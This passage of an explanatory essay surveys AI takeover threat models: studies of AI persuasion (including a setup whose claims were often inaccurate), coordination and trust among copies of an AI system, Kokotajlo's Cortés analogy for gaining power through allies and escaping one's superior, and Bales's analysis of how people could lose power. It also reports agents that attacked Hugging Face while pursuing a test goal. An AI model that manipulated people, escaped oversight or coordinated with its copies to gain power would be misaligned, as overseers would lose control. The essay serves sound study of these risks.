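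Mynavi News reports that Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. He wants a law requiring every leading company to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Each of these companies can stop its own model, but only a government could make them all stop.

### Persuasion and obedience

AI systems might gain influence over people by persuading them in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are more convincing evidence than answers to a questionnaire because donors have to give up money.

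In an earlier experiment, published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far conversations with 19 language models could shift the views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup shifted people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at first. About 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. The researchers paid people to take part, whereas anyone who meets such a system outside a study can end the conversation.

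Canvassers may be easy to outperform, at least in politics. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that contact from a campaign has no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. If that effect is zero, tripling it would change no votes, though an AI system might succeed where canvassers fail.

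Persuading people also differs from having authority over them, because a persuader has to make a new case each time, whereas a person with authority can give an order without explaining it. Someone persuaded to give a charity £10, for example, has not agreed to do what its fundraiser wants next week.

A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested something somewhat closer to obedience. People answered quiz questions for money while a partner tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. They chose the answer their partner wanted about 68% of the time when the partner was a Claude model and about 60% when it was a human who could earn a bonus for persuading them. People who follow advice often enough may stop checking it, which gives the adviser something close to authority. But the quiz lasted only a few minutes and the stakes were small.

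An AI system could gain authority without convincing the public if it convinced a few people whom others already obey, such as a company's directors or a country's generals. Sometimes a model can gain support without seeking it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI has since retired the model despite further protests.

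### A workforce of copies

One of Patel's readers replied that a single AI system is already a collective, because it can copy itself and pass on its memories. Amodei estimated in 2024 that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If each copy were as capable as an employee, a million copies working at ten times human speed, for 168 hours a week instead of 40, would do as much work as 42 million full-time employees.

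Faster AI systems also leave people less time to react. OpenAI needed about two and a half hours to end its training run in September. In that time, a system that works ten times as fast as a person could do about three working days of human work. At 100 times human speed, it could do more than six weeks' work.

The copies could act as an organisation only if they coordinated. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs, while the 1,200 agents involved in the Hugging Face incident formed 719,400. Human organisations handle the growing number of pairs with departments and managers. The agents coordinated in a simple way through a shared message board, which nobody had planned.

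Identical copies may still have conflicting aims, just as identical twins may compete for one job. If each copy pursues a high score on its own task, a thousand copies have a thousand different aims. They also receive different instructions and read different things. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues studied systems of several language models working together and found 14 kinds of failure, including ignoring another agent's input and not asking for clarification when a task was unclear. Newer models have probably overcome some of these problems.

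Copies of an AI system might trust one another more easily than people do, because each can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. Suppose two copies can each cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A copy that assigns probability q to the other making the same choice expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from cheating, so cooperating looks better if q is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because neither copy's choice causes the other's, and each would get 1 or 2 more by cheating, whatever the other did.

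Similarity also makes copies vulnerable. A message that tricks one may trick them all, and people can study one copy in a laboratory to learn how the rest are likely to behave.

### How Cortés came to rule Mexico

A small force can gain power over a large society without being more intelligent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and took the Aztec capital two years later. In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this conquest as a precedent for an AI takeover.

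Cortés started by escaping the authority of his own superior, Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. Velázquez had given him command of the expedition but then tried to take it back. Cortés sailed anyway. On the Mexican coast his men founded a town, whose council declared that he answered directly to the king of Spain.

Cortés then needed allies, but at first he could not speak to them. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom the people of Tabasco had given to the Spaniards, translated from Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, into Maya. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spanish shipwreck survivor, translated the Maya into Spanish. Cortés learned that many towns resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought him and then joined him. When the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital in June 1520 and killed hundreds of them, Tlaxcala sheltered the survivors. About 900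 Spaniards and a far larger army of allies captured the capital in August 1521, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders.

Historians such as Matthew Restall object to crediting the conquest of Mexico to a few hundred Spaniards. Cortés's letters to the king are an important source, but he had disobeyed his governor and so had good reason to exaggerate his control of events. The Tlaxcalans had their own aims and may have thought they were using him. Smallpox also weakened the Aztecs, which makes the case a poor guide to what technology and alliances can achieve by themselves. Kokotajlo's essay partly answers the smallpox objection with the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who captured the rich port of Malacca in 1511 with about 1,200 men and no epidemic. But holding a port with a fleet is much easier than governing an empire.

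The historians' version may be more worrying for people who expect to use AI against their rivals. Tlaxcala kept its own local government and some privileges for generations, but still came under Spanish rule. Its leaders had a good reason to help a small group of foreigners defeat a hated enemy, and they could not have known how many more Spaniards would follow. A country or company in conflict with a competitor might likewise give an AI system more access than it otherwise would. One difference is that Spain could send more people without the Tlaxcalans' consent, whereas new copies of an AI system need computers, which people still own.

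### Would people lose power if AI systems gained it?

People might keep much of their power even if AI systems became very powerful. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales assumes that AI systems will seek and gain substantial power without caring about human welfare, and asks how this would affect people.

One simple argument is that any power AI systems gain must come from someone else, probably us. Bales shows that this argument confuses two meanings of "power". "Power-to" is the capacity to do things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich while her patients become healthier. "Power-over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about things like money and technology, which give them power-to. It would take a further argument to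 show why people would lose power as a result.

Power-over can also be harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the players train, but they agree to this and benefit from it. Bales therefore distinguishes three ways people could actually lose power.

| Type of loss | What it means | What would make it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems use illegitimate power over people | They need human labour or fear human interference, and force works better than trade |
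| Incapacitation | People can no longer build good lives for themselves | AI systems pursue goals that no amount of resources would satisfy |
| Disenfranchisement | People no longer influence the course of civilisation | AI systems have large-scale goals that reach far into the future |

AI systems could dominate people only if they were neither too weak nor too strong, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Systems that are too weak can't control people, while those that are strong enough may not need human workers or be threatened by human resistance, so they would gain little from control. AI systems that improve gradually might pass through this range and dominate people only for a time. But the range may not exist, because any system able to control people might already be too capable to need them.

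Incapacitation could happen without this balance. An AI system that sought all the land and energy it could get might leave people too little to live on, without giving them an order. The risk depends largely on the scope and time span of its goals. A trading system that has to give advice on one share within the next minute needs few resources, while one that has to make as much money as possible, forever, would always have a use for more.

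People could be disenfranchised and still live comfortably. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might leave people alone out of slight concern for them, or because people had weapons that would make an attack not worth the losses. He leaves it partly open whether people in this situation would count as disempowered.

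Bales lists ten claims that the case for a radical loss of power draws on. Four are about goals, such as whether AI systems will have far-reaching ones and whether people will fail to control them. Three are about AI systems' ability to gain power, including whether people will hand it to them voluntarily. The other three concern the Goldilocks zone, the advantage of force over peaceful cooperation, and whether AI systems will gain resources at people's expense. Multiplying the ten claims' probabilities would underestimate the probability of such a loss, because the claims need not all be true and several of them tend to go together.

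Bales concludes that the case is fairly strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions hold, but he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative. He considers the question unsettled and leans towards scepticism. The events of 2026 support some of the claims more than others. Companies are voluntarily and quickly handing work to AI systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm while pursuing a goal, but the goal was only to pass a test, so they are poor evidence that AI systems will have unlimited ambitions.

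Bales also sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together deprive people of what they need, as locusts strip a field even though each eats very little. That possibility resembles the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear, so his doubts about a takeover are not a reason to dismiss their argument.
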